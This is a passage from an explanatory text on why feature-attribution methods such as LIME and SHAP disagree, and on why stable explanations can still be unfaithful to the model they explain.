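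Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. They ran the sampling methods until the explanations stopped changing or used far more samples than earlier work recommended, so sampling noise was probably not the main cause of disagreement. When they compared each method's top 11 words on news articles, most pairs of methods had fewer than one word in ten at the same rank. On photographs, where LIME and KernelSHAP both scored super-pixels, they shared 95% of their top features, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

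In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked people with machine learning experience to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Later work explains why many of these conflicts have no single right answer. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) showed that eight methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all approximate the black box near an input and differ only in what counts as near and how they measure error. It also proved that no method can be the best approximation in every neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that which of two methods is correct usually depends on which assumptions the user prefers. For example, in a review consisting of the words "great", "not" and "plot", "great" scores −0.2 by deletion and +0.1 as a Shapley value,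 and both scores are correct.

Disagreement between two methods is more informative when both estimate the same quantity, as KernelSHAP and averaging over random feature orderings do with Shapley values. If they use the same value function and disagree about the sign of "great", at least one estimate is inaccurate, and more queries to the model should bring the two closer. More queries wouldn't resolve a disagreement between Shapley values and the effect of deleting one word, because those are different quantities.

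Other researchers have tried to reduce disagreement directly. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) explores explaining documents in segments. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the black-box model itself so that explainers agree about it. This may help a developer who can still change the model, but it doesn't show which explanation of the original model was right.

Explainers can also agree on the top features but rank them differently. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features across the dataset. But the feature LIME ranked first, whether the applicant owned a home, was eleventh for SHAP. The rank correlation for the eight shared features was 0.43, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few features.

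### Stable explanations that are wrong

Users have reason to doubt an unstable explanation. If two runs with the same target give a feature opposite signs, at least one must be wrong. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that an explanation is correct, because both runs may be wrong in the same way.

Hwang and colleagues replaced SHAP's random background rows with a summary made by k-means clustering, which groups similar rows together. Repeated runs then agreed much more closely. But for a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features differed substantially from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows. The summary changes the value function, so the more consistent SHAP values were estimates of a different quantity.

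Smoothing carries a similar risk. Averaging an explanation with those of nearby inputs makes it less sensitive to small changes, but *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that this can make it much less faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) describes the extreme case, an explainer that returns the same scores for every input. This minimises the paper's measure of sensitivity, which is the largest change in the explanation within a small distance of the input. Conti and colleagues make the same point about k-stability, which is highest for any explainer that always returns the same set of distinct scores, even if they are arbitrary.

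An explainer can be stable without being faithful to the model. Suppose an explainer for loan decisions always ranked income first, debt second and age third. Its ranking would stay the same under a new random seed, its top two features would always include its top one, and similar applicants would get identical explanations. But the explanations would also stay the same if the bank replaced its credit model with random decisions, because the explainer never queries the model.
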